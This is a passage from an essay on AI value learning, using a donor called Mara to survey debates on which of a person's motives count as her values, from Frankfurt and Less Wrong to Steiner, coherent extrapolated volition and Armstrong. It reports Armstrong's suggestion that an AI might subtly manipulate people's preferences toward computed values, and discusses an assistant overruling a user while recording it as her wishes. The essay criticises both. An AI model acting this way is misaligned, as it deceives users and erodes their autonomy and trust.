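Mara's behaviour cannot settle whether she values recognition, so whoever builds her assistant has to supply a rule for deciding. In 2009, writers on two linked blogs, Overcoming Bias and Less Wrong, argued about such rules, first in relation to drinking and procrastination and, within months, in relation to AI. Philosophers had been debating since the 1970s which of a person's motives are truly her own.

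### The drinker who says he wants to stop

The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that much talk of weak self-control is social desirability bias, the tendency to say what sounds good. Suppose a man loses his wife and children because he drinks, and he sincerely prefers drinking to keeping them. People would be horrified if he admitted this but would pity him if he said he had been a fool, and he can keep drinking either way. His remorse is then poor evidence that he wants to stop.

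Scott Alexander, blogging as Yvain, discussed this "cynic's theory" of weak will in *Would Your Real Preferences Please Stand Up?* (2009). He had once found it plausible, but it did not match his own experience. When he browsed the web instead of studying, he never thought he was fooling anyone, and he had tried anti-procrastination techniques that he told no one about. A cynic can reply that people who want to fool others begin by fooling themselves, so the drinker's remorse may be sincere.

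Alexander argued that this reply makes the cynic's theory equivalent to the naive theory it was meant to replace. Under both, the conscious mind now determines what the drinker says and unconscious processes determine what he does. The only difference is which preference is called real. In the naive theory, he really wants to stop and something unconscious hijacks his actions, whereas in the cynic's theory he really wants to drink and his conscious mind hijacks his account of himself. This is an everyday version of the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann later proved. The equivalence does not cover a drinker who knowingly lies, since he might express no remorse in a private diary.

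The choice of label affects how other people treat someone. Alexander imagined a wealthy woman who belongs to environmental organisations and wants higher taxes to pay for conservation, but drives a car that burns a lot of fuel and rarely sorts her rubbish. A friend who accepts the naive theory might help her to recycle, while a cynic might conclude that she cares little about the environment. One commenter saw no conflict in the example, arguing that her own rubbish makes no noticeable difference, so she can consistently want a law that binds everyone without bothering to act alone.

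Alexander sided with the conscious mind because it is "potentially rational", is informed by morality and has experiences. Robin Hanson objected that this assumed the answer. Alexander then gave examples of what his unconscious mind did. It made him nervous in supposedly haunted houses, though he did not believe in ghosts, and stopped him from asking someone out when the worst she could do was say no. His obsessive-compulsive disorder also gave him urges, such as to close a door eighty-two times. He saw no reason to respect those urges, and his other unconscious urges seemed to him much the same.

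Hanson replied that the conscious mind was judging its own merits, and that examples of foolish unconscious impulses do not show which side is wiser on average. Alexander answered that he also had to use conscious reasoning to decide that creationists are wrong, and nobody counts that against the conclusion. Alexander was right that people cannot avoid judging with the mind they have. But Hanson reasonably asked for a comparison, since Alexander had picked cases where the impulse was foolish.

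Another commenter described a case where his impulse was better than his plan. Three days before an exam, he had locked himself out of Facebook and planned to study at home. A friend persuaded him to go out instead, and he still did very well in the exam. He suggested asking which choice a person feels better about afterwards, and found that he usually, but not always, preferred his conscious plans. This test would not settle Mara's case if she feels delighted at the charity dinner and embarrassed the next morning.

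Hanson doubted the conscious mind because of the job he thought it did. In *Resolving Your Hypocrisy*, he compares it to a company's public relations department, which finds noble reasons for decisions made mostly for profit but has some influence because it can warn the boss that a plan will look bad. Someone who notices a gap between her ideals and her behaviour can either start living up to the ideals or admit that she cares less about them than she thought. Hanson guessed that most people, if forced to be more honest, would admit they cared less. Yudkowsky replied that even if he was mistaken about the causes of his actions, he had still chosen his ideals, and his task was to enforce them.

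If Hanson's guess about how honesty affects people is right, Mara would probably shrug when shown her record and accept that she likes being thanked. The accuracy and endorsement standards would then agree more often than people's first denials suggest.

### An unconscious part that rewrites conscious goals

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, connected this debate to AI in December 2009. Some people concerned about advanced AI hoped that a machine could extract human preferences and extrapolate them into a consistent form. The best-known scheme was Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" of 2004, in which an AI would act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. In *A Master-Slave Model of Human Preferences*, Dai described an imaginary agent and asked what such a scheme should extract from it.

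The agent has two parts. The unconscious part, which Dai called the master, wants health, sex, status and power, but cannot move the body or speak. It influences the conscious part, the slave, by giving it pleasure and pain and by changing its goals directly. The conscious part decides what to do and say, and does not know about this influence. It might be obsessed with number theory because that is a way to win status as a mathematician. Then one day it realises that abstract mathematics is a waste of time and that it should go into politics and philanthropy. This feels like a sudden insight, but the real cause is that the unconscious part has found a better route to status.

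Such an agent would resemble people in several ways. It would sincerely say that it loved mathematics for its own sake. It would seek power for altruistic reasons, then lose interest in altruism once its power was secure. In Dai's model, Mara's compassion for the hungry is real, but it comes from a hidden wish for status. If giving stopped earning her admiration, her compassion would fade without her knowing why.

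Commenters doubted that real minds work like this. One argued that if the unconscious part controlled pain for its own purposes, it would switch pain off whenever pain was useless, and torture would not hurt. The commenter also thought that far too few people gain status through mathematics for status to explain why so many take it up, and suggested that such obsessions are side effects of a general tendency to pursue whatever society encourages. Yudkowsky accepted that people are subject to pleasure, pain and subtle influences on their beliefs, but denied that anything with coherent goals is behind these forces. He called humans "slaves with dead masters" because their drives evolved for an environment that no longer exists.

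### Whose preferences should the machine extract?

Dai considered three answers. One was to treat the agent as a single individual whose ultimate goals are those of the unconscious part. A large computer program may use a smaller routine to sort a list, but that doesn't mean the program values sorted lists. By this reasoning, Mara feeds the hungry only as a means to status, even though she sincerely believes otherwise.

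Dai saw two difficulties with this answer. The unconscious part may not be conscious of anything, and perhaps only conscious beings matter morally. The conscious part also controls what the agent does, so it could rebel, for instance by writing an altruistic AI and turning it on before the unconscious part could remove the altruism. Yudkowsky's objection is more serious. If there is no hidden agent with coherent goals, this answer gives the machine no preferences to adopt.

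Another answer was to extract only the conscious part's preferences. Dai worried that these change when it suits the unconscious part. A machine that examined the mathematician in January would promote number theory, while one that examined him in June would promote philanthropy. This dependence on timing seemed wrong to Dai.

One commenter had no objection, since chance largely determines whom people fall in love with and they don't love the person any less for that. Another raised a different problem: a machine that takes the conscious part's word as final would stop a ten-year-old boy from ever growing up, because he may want sweets and video games and think girls are disgusting. Someone else, who was glad to have outgrown those tastes, replied that for the boy he had been fifteen years earlier, the change was "tantamount to death". Dai later added that he had come to feel much more sympathy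 for people who give up their old interests for political causes late in life.

A change of goals can therefore look like manipulation to a person beforehand and like growth afterward. If Mara at thirty would reject her wish for recognition, but at sixty would happily accept it, the endorsement standard can't rely on her approval on reflection without also specifying the age at which she reflects. Giving her more time to think doesn't help, because thinking also changes her.

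### Bargaining with the part that disagrees

Dai's remaining answer was a compromise between the two parts, which he took to be Hanson's position. He said he did not understand the reasons for it and asked someone to explain them.

That May, Hanson made the general argument in *Prefer Peace* that no side of a divided mind is strong enough to win outright, so all-out internal war risks destroying everything, and each side can expect to get more from a deal. His readers mostly disagreed. Treder (2009), in *Getting Past Us vs. Them*, quotes his complaint that they preferred to take sides and look for better ways to win.

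Caplan (2009) objected that some sides may be better at conflict than at compromise, and that one willing side is enough to start a fight. A commenter on his post explained when Hanson's claim holds. Suppose two sides dispute something worth 100, one of them has a 70% chance of winning, and each would lose 10 by fighting. The stronger side expects 60 from the fight and the weaker side expects 20. That leaves 20 to share, so a split of 65 to 35 is better for both, however good the stronger side is at fighting. But if the weaker side wrongly believes it has a 60% chance, it expects 50, and the two sides together demand 110, which is more than there is to split. Commenters added that the sides must also be honest about what they want, be able to keep a deal, and be fighting over something they can divide.

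A deal between two motives is plausible for a student who wants to study all evening but can't stop browsing. She may waste four hours in half-hearted study, when two hours of work followed by two of browsing would satisfy both motives better. One of Alexander's commenters suggested finding such deals by asking what the person gets from the habit. People who try to suppress a habit usually focus on the behaviour they dislike and never ask this, so they can't look for a better way to get the same thing. If Mara enjoys the printed list because it makes her feel part of a community, volunteering at the food bank might give her that feeling and also feed people.

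Hanson replied to Dai in the comments that a compromise would give the conscious part goals closer to those of the unconscious part, so that they needed less rewriting and came as less of a surprise. The drawback is that idealistic goals attract friends and allies, and a person whose conscious aims were closer to her real drives would have to be more open about them. Dai then asked whether the conscious part would still owe the unconscious part anything if it could take over completely, for example by building a powerful AI with values it chose. Hanson said he could hardly imagine such a takeover without a complete redesign of the human mind, and that he had no reliable opinion about that.

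Dai's question showed that if compromise is wise only because neither side can win, the reason for it disappears once a machine can make one side win. An assistant that automatically sent Mara's money to the food bank would already let her conscious aims win in one small area. To defend compromise even then, Hanson would have to show that the unconscious part's interests matter in themselves. He had asked Alexander how anyone knew that unconscious processes had no experiences. Alexander replied that he had no reason to believe in a second person inside his head.

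### Drives that cannot keep a bargain

Alexander (2010) extended Dai's model in *Conflicts Between Mental Subagents*. He explained in the comments why evolution might have produced a conscious part with its own ideals. People who could not signal good motives would do badly socially, and those who signalled them but never acted on them would not be believed, so the ideals must affect behaviour at least some of the time. He was partly inspired by a complaint that many people volunteered to help an AI research institute but few finished the projects they were given. He noticed that he did the same.

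Several readers disliked the two-part picture. One wrote that being conflicted did not mean having two minds, and that she had never felt divided. Another compared the theory to the epicycles that astronomers once added to save a bad model of the planets. Alexander conceded that the theory sounded crazy, but said it was no crazier than the facts required.

In 2011 he replied to the case for compromise. He argued that people should negotiate only with intelligent beings, and that unconscious drives are more like tornadoes. Nobody could offer tornadoes a few empty villages in return for sparing the towns, because a tornado cannot keep a promise and does not want to destroy towns. It can still be sensible to indulge a drive now and then, as foresters let small fires burn to prevent large ones, but foresters do this because they understand how fires spread, not to be fair to the fire.

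Alexander used two imaginary buttons to argue that a craving is not a real preference. A dieter who sees a cookie feels an urge to eat it, but if the cookie were gone, he would have no urge to press a button that put one straight into his stomach. He would gladly press a button that removed the urge itself. A boy who wants to become an astronaut would press a button that made him one and refuse a button that removed the desire. A commenter objected that someone who wants heroin, unlike the dieter, will invent new ways of getting it, and Alexander agreed that his model was too simple.

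| Desire | Would the person press a button that delivers the thing? | Would he press a button that removes the desire? |
|---|---|---|
| A dieter's urge for a cookie | No | Yes |
| A boy's wish to be an astronaut | Yes | No |
| An unwilling addict's craving for heroin | Yes | Yes |

The button that delivers the desired thing tests whether a motive is a goal rather than a habit or an inherited reaction. The button that removes the desire tests whether the person endorses it. Only the astronaut's wish passes both tests. The addict's craving passes the first and fails the second, so an observer could cite the first result to count it among the addict's values or the second to exclude it. The buttons therefore do not settle which standard to use.

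They are also hard to apply to a motive the person denies. Mara might readily press the button that removes a wish for recognition, because she believes she has no such wish.

### What makes a motive one's own

Frankfurt's analysis of the unwilling addict supports the endorsement standard, because it treats a craving that the addict does not want to be moved by as an outside force. Gary Watson's 1975 paper *Free Agency* questioned this analysis. The addict's wish to be free of his craving is itself a desire, so why should it count as his own more than the craving does? If the reason is that he approves of the wish, the same question applies to that approval, and so on without end. Frankfurt later offered ways to stop this regress. In the 1990s he proposed that a person is wholehearted about a desire when she is satisfied with it, meaning that she has no interest in changing it, so she does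 not need a further desire approving of it.

That avoids the regress but raises other problems. People can be satisfied with a desire because they are tired, or because they have never had a chance to want anything else, as Gabriel's worry about people who have had little all their lives suggests. Frankfurt's account is also better suited to disowned motives than to denied ones. The addict knows about his craving and has taken a side, but Mara can't take a side on her wish for recognition while she doesn't believe it exists.

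Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder made a different objection in *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self* (1999). Their main example is Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, a man escaping from slavery. Huck believes, as he was taught, that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, so he sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in. When two armed men looking for runaways ask whether the man on his raft is white or black, Huck finds that he can't give Jim up and says white. Afterwards he feels miserable, because he thinks he has done wrong and was too weak to do right.

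Huck considers his sympathy for Jim a failure of will. He disowns it, and on Frankfurt's view it would be hard to call the kindness his own. Yet most readers think Huck deserves credit for it and that it shows who he is. Arpaly and Schroeder proposed that people deserve more praise for a good act, and more blame for a bad one, when the beliefs and desires behind it are better integrated into their whole personality. A motive is well integrated when it is deeply held and does not conflict with other deeply held motives. Huck's friendship with Jim fits this description better than the property rules he learned do.

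Judging a motive by how well it is integrated with the other things a person cares about could help with rejected motives, because it treats neither behaviour nor approval as decisive. The addict's craving is strong but poorly integrated, because it conflicts with his love for his family, his work and his plans. Mara's wish for recognition might be well integrated if it also shaped her friendships and career and rarely interfered with anything else she cared about. It would then be more her own than a vague belief that she ought to be above such things. It would be less her own if it appeared only when she saw donor lists and led her away from causes she had supported for years.

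Arpaly and Schroeder were explaining praise and blame, however, whereas Mara's assistant has to decide what to promote. A man's deep and consistent cruelty may be fully his own, and a good reason to blame him, without being a good reason for a machine to help him indulge it. Someone also has to judge which motives are deep, and nearly everyone Huck knew agreed with his belief about property.

### People find their own values in others

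Another reason for caution about Huck is that modern readers may be calling his sympathy his real self because they approve of it and despise the rules he was taught.

In *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe described people who changed their behaviour and asked participants whether the new behaviour reflected the person's true self. Participants were more likely to say so when the change was for the better, as when a neglectful father became a caring one, than when it was for the worse. What counted as better depended on the participant's own values, so liberals and conservatives disagreed about which behaviour came from the true self when they disagreed about which was right.

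The research also tested whether people tend to place the true self in feelings, or in beliefs. If a man believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men, someone who locates the true self in feelings would always see his attraction as his true self, and someone who locates it in considered beliefs would always choose his convictions. The results fit neither pattern. Participants' moral views influenced their answers whether a feeling or a belief was behind the behaviour.

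In 2015 Newman, Julian De Freitas and Knobe linked the belief in a good true self to judgements about what a person values, whether they are happy and whether they have shown weakness of will. People are more willing to say that someone values a thing when they think the thing is good. De Freitas and colleagues later found the same belief in three cultures that psychologists class as more collectivist, and even among people with a low opinion of humanity. These studies used short stories about strangers, and participants might pay more attention to the facts when judging an old friend.

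Armstrong proposes giving machines the assumptions that people share when they interpret each other. But when people judge questions such as whether an act was a weakness or an expression of someone's values, they may be reporting their own morals. A model trained on the judgements of people who disapprove of vanity would tend to class Mara's wish for recognition as a bias, while one trained on the judgements of people who see nothing wrong with enjoying praise would class it as a value on the same evidence. Both models could predict their judges' answers perfectly.

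Alexander and Caplan may have been doing something similar with the drinker, though the studies cannot show that about two particular people. The results leave open whether there is a fact about what a person values, but they show that even strong agreement among observers is weak evidence of it when the observers share a moral view. Mara's own judgement has the same weakness. She may identify her true self with her wish to feed the hungry simply because she admires generosity.

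### Endorsement and the wish for approval

A recent theory goes further and traces people's approval of their own motives to the kind of motive that Mara denies. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns from reward, proposed in a 2025 series of Less Wrong posts that humans have an innate drive he calls Approval Reward. It makes a person feel good when other people, especially those she admires, are pleased with her.

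After enough experience of being praised, a person learns to get some of the same good feeling from merely imagining that someone she admires would be pleased. She can then feel proud when nobody is watching, both of what she does and of what she wants. On Byrnes's account, when a desire feels like part of oneself and not like a mere urge, much of that feeling is pride in having the desire. Byrnes holds that considered desires and cravings both come from the brain's reward system, by different routes, although people tend to think that their considered desires come from a different and better source.

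The theory implies, oddly, that Mara rejects the wish for approval because she wants approval. She dislikes the idea that she gives for recognition because she wants to be the sort of person who doesn't, and she wants that because people she admires look down on vanity. Hanson's public relations department would then choose which of her desires she calls her own, as well as inventing noble reasons for her behaviour.

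Byrnes's theory is a proposal based on everyday observation and ideas about reinforcement learning, and nobody has identified a brain circuit that works exactly as it describes. Psychologists have ample evidence that people care about approval, as Anderson and colleagues' review of status showed, but this does not establish that endorsement comes from approval. People sometimes hold to a conviction that everyone around them despises. Byrnes can explain this by saying that they imagine the approval of a dead parent, a hero or a future generation. This may be true in many cases, but the theory would become hard to test if any conviction could be attributed to the approval of some imagined admirer.

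Even if the theory is true, endorsement would not be worthless. A motive's origin does not settle whether it is sincere, as the case of evolved emotions showed, and Mara can truly want to be free of vanity whatever taught her to want it. But the theory does undermine the claim that endorsed motives deserve authority because they come from a purer source. Alexander's defence of the conscious mind relied partly on this kind of claim, since he contrasted rational conscious goals with crude unconscious ones. Frankfurt's view depends on it less, because he cares whether a person is satisfied with a desire, not how she became satisfied with it.

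A better defence of endorsement is that people can give reasons for the motives they approve of, notice when those reasons conflict, and change their minds when they learn something new. A craving for heroin, by contrast, does not weaken because the addict hears a good argument. How well this defence applies to Mara depends on what changes her mind. If she turns against her wish for recognition after learning that it directs money to lavish dinners instead of food, she is responding to a reason that bears on what she cares about. If she rejects the wish when she imagines telling her sister, who despises showing off, and accepts it when she imagines telling a friend who loves parties, she is responding to the imagined audience. In that case, an assistant would have little more reason to follow her verdict than to follow the motive itself.

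## Should an AI model people the way they want to be modelled?

The endorsement standard gives Mara a say over which of her motives count, but an observer still decides how to describe them. The most deferential proposal lets her decide that too. In *Reducing Goodhart*, a series of blog posts on AI alignment from about 2021, Charlie Steiner argues that an AI should learn how people want to be modelled and infer their preferences from that kind of model.

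He starts from Goodhart's law, the observation that when you optimise a stand-in for what you want, the two tend to diverge. If a 100-question test tracks how much students know, and schools do whatever raises scores, teachers will end up teaching only those 100 answers. Researchers usually apply the law to value learning by imagining that each person has a set of true values and the AI learns a close copy. If the AI pursues the copy hard enough, it will reach situations where the copy differs from the true values.

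Steiner argues that a person is a physical system and that preferences exist only within a model of that system, so there is no original set of preferences for the model to match. Anyone who infers a person's preferences has to decide what to do when she says different things at different times, and how to extend her preferences to situations she has never met. Different reasonable decisions produce different preferences, so two observers can agree on every fact about a reluctant addict and still disagree about whether he wants heroin.

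Infante and colleagues took a similar view of Joe's choice between cake and fruit, but Steiner makes the claim about human values in general.

### Why not use the most accurate model?

Steiner thinks that if we choose whichever model of a person predicts her best, it might contain nothing anyone would recognise as a value. In *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong’s “Research Agenda v0.9”*, a 2019 post, he argues that human values appear only at a middle level of description, more abstract than biology and less abstract than population statistics. An AI trained only to predict will tend towards more detailed levels. A perfect simulation of Mara's brain cells could forecast every gift without representing charity or vanity.

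A reader replied that knowledge of the lower level should help, since the AI could express values in terms of that level, and that people learn one another's values even though no two brains are alike. Steiner answered with the example of health. Today, someone who wants to be healthy and someone who wants to keep her organs as they are would choose the same treatments. With better technology, the first might be happy to become a cyborg, while the second would refuse. The AI could not tell from an accurate description of the body which of these a person wants.

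People also use several models of themselves at once. When Steiner says that he likes dancing, he is modelling his day as made up of activities. When he says that he likes the taste of sugar, he is modelling it as made up of momentary sensations. It is obvious to him that he should not give up dancing to stay at home eating sugar, but neither model contains this judgement, which is about how to combine them. He calls such judgements meta-preferences. They cover which of our preferences we endorse, how to settle conflicts between them, and how we want others to model us.

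On Steiner's view, the AI should describe Mara's attraction to recognition as a want or a bias depending on which description she wants it to use. No test of her behaviour could settle the question, so someone has to supply a normative assumption, and she seems to have a better claim to do that than a programmer who has never met her.

### One model for planning, another for values

Deference would be reckless if the AI also used people's accounts of themselves to forecast events, because plans that relied on Mara's account of her giving would fail. Steiner therefore has the AI use two models. The AI plans with its most accurate model of the world, which includes everything it knows about how Mara responds to publicity. It infers her preferences from the model that best fits her opinions about how they should be modelled.

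Suppose Mara wants to give $50 a month, and the accurate model predicts that she would drop a private pledge by spring but keep a public one. The assistant can suggest the public pledge for that reason, while counting only the food that reaches people as a gain for her. This lets it take account of how recognition affects her without treating recognition as one of her goals.

She may still dislike an assistant that uses her vanity in this way, even for a purpose she approves of. In the last post of the series, *Goodhart: Endgame*, Steiner acknowledges that people can have preferences about how the whole AI operates. Designers therefore can't apply people's wishes about modelling to only one component.

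The AI must also translate between the two models to score a forecast by Mara's preferences. Her preferred model includes concepts like "helping" and "the hungry", whereas the accurate model may use quite different ones. Steiner lists this translation among his unsolved problems, along with whether the AI should plan using the models that contain values or only in its own terms. He has suggested that the structure people prefer might instead "live inside" the accurate model. He has not written a formal version of either idea because he thinks it would have to leave blanks where the hard problems are.

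### Inferring how someone wants to be modelled

To defer to Mara, the AI must find out how she wants it to model her. It can infer this only from her words and actions, and it already needs a model of her to interpret them. If it asks her how to interpret them, it also needs a model of her to interpret her answer.

In his summary, Steiner counts modelling people in ways that their meta-preferences disapprove of as a kind of bad behaviour, and he says of this definition, "This is self-referential. I think that's acceptable." The AI has to start from some choices that no human was asked about, such as the decision to learn the values of humans and not those of the evolutionary process that produced them. From a rough first model, it can infer some of people's wishes about how they are modelled, adjust the model to respect them, and repeat.

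The problem is that the method an AI ends up with may depend on the one it started with. Suppose Mara tells two AIs that her words should count for more than her habits. The first starts out mostly trusting what people say, so it accepts the request and gives her words more weight. The second starts out mostly trusting behaviour. It has noticed that her words and habits disagree, so it treats the request as another self-flattering remark and gives her words less weight. With each round of updating, the two AIs move further apart, and each takes its own method to be confirmed.

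Steiner admits that the result depends on the starting point and says researchers need to make sure the process leads somewhere sensible. But at first the designers will decide what counts as sensible, so his proposal reduces the influence of their assumptions without removing it.

He thinks many models of a person are acceptable, so he worries less about this than he would if each person had one true set of values. But he wants to avoid cases where the acceptable models differ wildly. In his example, an AI has ten models of someone's taste in food. Nine score an unusual meal at 2 out of 10, and the last scores it at 1,000 out of 10. The average is 101.8, far above the score of any ordinary meal, so an AI that maximises the average will serve it. Averaging would make sense if exactly one model were true and nobody knew which. If none is uniquely true, the AI can reasonably give the pessimistic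 models more weight, and people who don't want to eat a meal that nine of the ten models score at 2 would prefer that it did.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The scheme behind Dai's question about extrapolating preferences also lets people's wishes govern how a machine interprets them, but it uses the wishes of an improved version of those people. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) gives the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he wants a diamond and thinks it is inside, when it is actually in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his "volition", what he would choose if he knew the facts, is to take box B. Yudkowsky wanted a powerful AI to act on humankind's collective volition, extrapolated to a point where people knew more, thought faster, had matured together and were closer to the people they wished to be. The AI would act only where these extrapolated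 wishes agreed.

The definition ends with "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted". Yudkowsky uses the last clause to let the whole process rewrite or replace itself if people would want that, which is broader than Steiner's proposal, though the clause sounds similar. The preceding clause is closer to Steiner's concern because it limits the AI to desires that a person would want included. The AI would therefore check whether Fred wants a given desire to count before determining what Fred wants.

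Yudkowsky answers the regress by taking it in steps. Nobody can start by finding out what Fred would call wisdom if he were wiser, because that already requires a definition of wisdom. But the AI can work out what Fred would call wisdom if he knew more and thought faster, then ask that improved Fred the same question, and so on. It also tracks how far each extrapolation is from the real Fred. Yudkowsky calls the distance short if Fred would readily agree once someone explained the extrapolation, medium if he would need long education and argument first, and long if he would find it incomprehensible. Distant extrapolations could prevent things more easily than they could cause them.

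In one of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. The AI looks inside Fred's mind and finds that he hates Steve and that his stated reason is a rationalisation. It also finds that Fred believes hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes one day to be free of it. With less hatred, he would be horrified at his plan. The AI therefore excludes the murder from Fred's volition. Yudkowsky calls this a medium-distance extrapolation.

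Here the AI rejects Fred's interpretation of himself as factually wrong, then uses Fred's own ideals to judge the motive it found. If it treated Mara the same way, it could correct her account despite her denial. But finding that she wants recognition would not make recognition one of her values. The AI would have to work out whether a better-informed Mara would want that wish to count.

Nobody can extrapolate a mind in this detail. Yudkowsky wrote in the essay that he had revised parts of it within two days. He also thought the method was dangerous for people to use on each other. Between friends, he wrote, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He thought AIs needed different precautions, such as a "Last Judge", a person who would inspect the predicted outcome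 and could only approve or stop it.

### Preferences inside mental models

Armstrong's 2019 research agenda aims for a less idealised result, a single reward function that adequately combines a person's current preferences. The function is built from partial preferences, which are comparisons within a person's own mental model between two versions of a situation that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor, or being embarrassed with witnesses rather than without them.

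These comparisons take place in the head, so the theorem that behaviour fits any reward function does not rule out finding them. Armstrong acknowledges that calling them preferences is a normative assumption. The definition gives a clearer test for Mara than her behaviour could. If she pictures the printed list with and without her name and prefers the first picture, she has a partial preference for recognition, even if she would never say so. If the list only reminds her to give, she has no such preference. Applying the test would require much better ways of reading mental models than anyone has. In the meantime, Armstrong suggests using what people say in situations where they are likely to be honest.

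At any moment, a person is using only a few of her mental models, so the AI has to ask questions to discover the others. But questions can create new preferences, especially if the questions are long or the questioner cares about the answer. Armstrong therefore relies on how people would answer "one-step hypotheticals", short questions that need little scene-setting and leave the person's frame of mind nearly unchanged. He would give less weight to answers about extreme situations, where familiar concepts may no longer apply.

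Meta-preferences then adjust the weights. For example, a wish to be more generous raises the weight of generous preferences and lowers that of selfish ones. Each meta-preference may refer only to preferences below it, so that none can increase its own weight. A higher preference doesn't automatically override a lower one. In Armstrong's example, a vague desire to meet some formal standard of behaviour need not overrule a strong love for a particular person.

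Suppose that Mara's wish to help has a weight of 5 and her wish for recognition a weight of 4, and that her dislike of vanity halves the weight of the wish for recognition to 2. The accuracy standard would count that wish in full and the endorsement standard would exclude it, so Armstrong's method gives a result between them, much like the compromise that Dai considered. I made up these numbers, and how far her disapproval should reduce the weight is a further choice.

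 Armstrong concedes that there are many ways to carry out the combination and hopes that all the reasonable ones avoid disasters.

Steiner's worry about the agenda also applies to his own proposal. He wrote that people "often say things about meta-reasoning that would be disastrous if implemented", and that a wish to preserve their self-image can lead them to say foolish things about remote situations. The reader who had defended accurate models suggested that the AI should look for cases where its candidate interpretations disagree and ask people about those. Steiner doubted that people could answer such questions reliably. The reader replied that if no human judgement can be trusted, there is no hope of building a good AI, since humans have to build it.

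### Steering people towards their computed values

Armstrong expected that a person told by an AI "this is what you really prefer" would almost inevitably say no, partly because people reject values that others impose on them. He proposed involving her in constructing the values so that she would be more willing to accept them. He added that if the designers were confident that the computed values were safe, they might want the AI to "subtly manipulate" her preferences towards them.

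A reader asked why anyone would want that. Armstrong explained that people's preferences are inconsistent, so a person might insist on slightly different values just because a machine had told her what hers were. The reader replied that the AI could let people rebel and change the result. The reader added that people might learn over time that being capricious did not serve them well, but if they discovered the manipulation, they would rebel more and trust the AI less.

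The reader's objection is strong. Armstrong's short questions are meant to stop the AI from influencing the preferences it is trying to learn, and steering people afterwards would bring that influence back. It would also hide mistakes. If the AI wrongly concluded that Mara wants recognition and then nudged her until she did, nobody could tell from her later contentment that it had been wrong.

### Who may speak for a person's real self?

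The best-known warning in political philosophy about people who claim to know what others really want is Isaiah Berlin's *Two Concepts of Liberty*, his 1958 inaugural lecture at Oxford. He distinguished negative freedom, the absence of interference by others, from positive freedom, being one's own master. He valued both but thought positive freedom was easier to abuse. Someone who wants to master herself may come to think of her reason as her real self and her impulses as something lower. A ruler can then claim to know what her real self wants better than she does, and force her to do it in the name of her own freedom.

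Berlin accepted that coercing someone for a good she cannot see might sometimes be justified. He objected to the further claim that, because her real self has agreed, she is not being coerced at all. An assistant that cancels Mara's charity dinner and sends the money to the food bank may benefit her. But if it records this as carrying out her wishes, it conceals that it overruled her. The same is true of an assistant that books the dinner against her protests because it has detected a hidden wish for status.

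Charles Taylor replied in his 1979 essay *What's Wrong with Negative Liberty* that inner obstacles can make people less free even when nobody interferes with them. An irrational fear of public speaking may make a man give up a career he would find fulfilling, or his spite may ruin a relationship that matters greatly to him. To call these feelings obstacles, we have to judge which of his purposes matter most. He can be mistaken about that, so he can't be the final authority on whether he is free.

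This does not make anyone else the authority. Taylor pointed out that one can accept his argument and still hold that people differ too much for any official doctrine to tell each of them how to live. At most, wise people who know someone intimately can advise her. This is less reassuring with a value learner, which needs no general doctrine and might have a more detailed picture of Mara than her friends do. Berlin's warning therefore matters more as the models improve, because accurate forecasts make a claim to know her real self more convincing even though they don't show what she values.

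In *Facts and Values* (1986), Peter Railton, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, limited how far an account of someone's good may depart from that person's own outlook. He wrote that an idea of a person's good would be "intolerably alienated" if it could fail to engage him. Railton argued that what is good for someone must be something he would find at least somewhat attractive if he were rational and aware of the facts.

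In another paper from that year, Railton described a traveller called Lonnie, who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk because it reminds him of home. He is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the real one to drink clear fluids. The real Lonnie doesn't want them yet, but the recommendation connects with his existing wish to feel better. Railton's condition is therefore weaker than deference, since it lets an adviser contradict what a person says now. It still excludes a computed reward function that Mara would not care about even after she understood everything about it.

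The condition does not settle whether recognition is good for her, because recognition probably attracts her as heroin attracts an addict. To decide what is good for a person, Railton relies on what a fully informed version of her would want her actual self to want. Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that such a version may be impossible, because some lives can only be understood by living them, and living one can make a person unable to appreciate another.

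### A flattering self-image that harms others

Mara's account of herself does little damage. A contrasting example is Tom, an invented manager who thinks of himself as a tough but caring teacher. A model that attributes to him a wish to dominate predicts his behaviour better than his own account does, because he is harshest with junior staff who have outperformed him, and mostly when others are watching. Tom denies this motive and asks his AI assistant, which schedules meetings and drafts his feedback, to model him as a teacher.

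Deferring to Tom's own account protects his staff, provided that the assistant keeps Steiner's two models apart. It takes the goal of improving his staff from Tom's account, and its forecasts from the accurate model, which shows that public criticism drives the best of them away. So it drafts specific comments and arranges to deliver them in private. An assistant that followed the accuracy standard would have more reason to help Tom criticise his staff in public. Fred's case works the same way, since a real concern to protect people would give him no reason to kill Steve unless Steve were actually dangerous.

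The protection disappears if Tom also decides how the assistant models everyone else. He may insist that staff who resign were weak, and that people who cry in meetings are learning. The assistant's forecasts would then support whatever he already does. The assistant can reasonably defer to Tom about what he wants, but not about what happens to his staff. Steiner's rule alone does not make this distinction, because he allows people to have wishes about how the whole AI operates.

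After studying the evidence, Tom might also drop the flattering account and decide that he enjoys frightening people and sees nothing wrong with it. Armstrong accepts that his method would then produce a cruel reward function, since it removes factual mistakes but keeps evil wishes. His agenda doesn't cover how to combine different people's values, but he suggests first removing preferences for harming others. Yudkowsky says he would refuse to murder Steve for Fred, whatever Fred's volition turned out to be, because helping someone does not require abandoning one's own ethics. Tom's staff need a similar limit on what the assistant will do to them, and it has to hold whether or not anyone learns what motivates Tom.

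## What does a person's denial or agreement show?

When a value learner attributes a motive to Mara, her agreement or denial is evidence about whether she has it. The strength of that evidence depends on why she gave that answer. Psychoanalysts faced this problem long before value learners existed, because their work involved telling patients about wishes they did not know they had.

### The patient's yes and no

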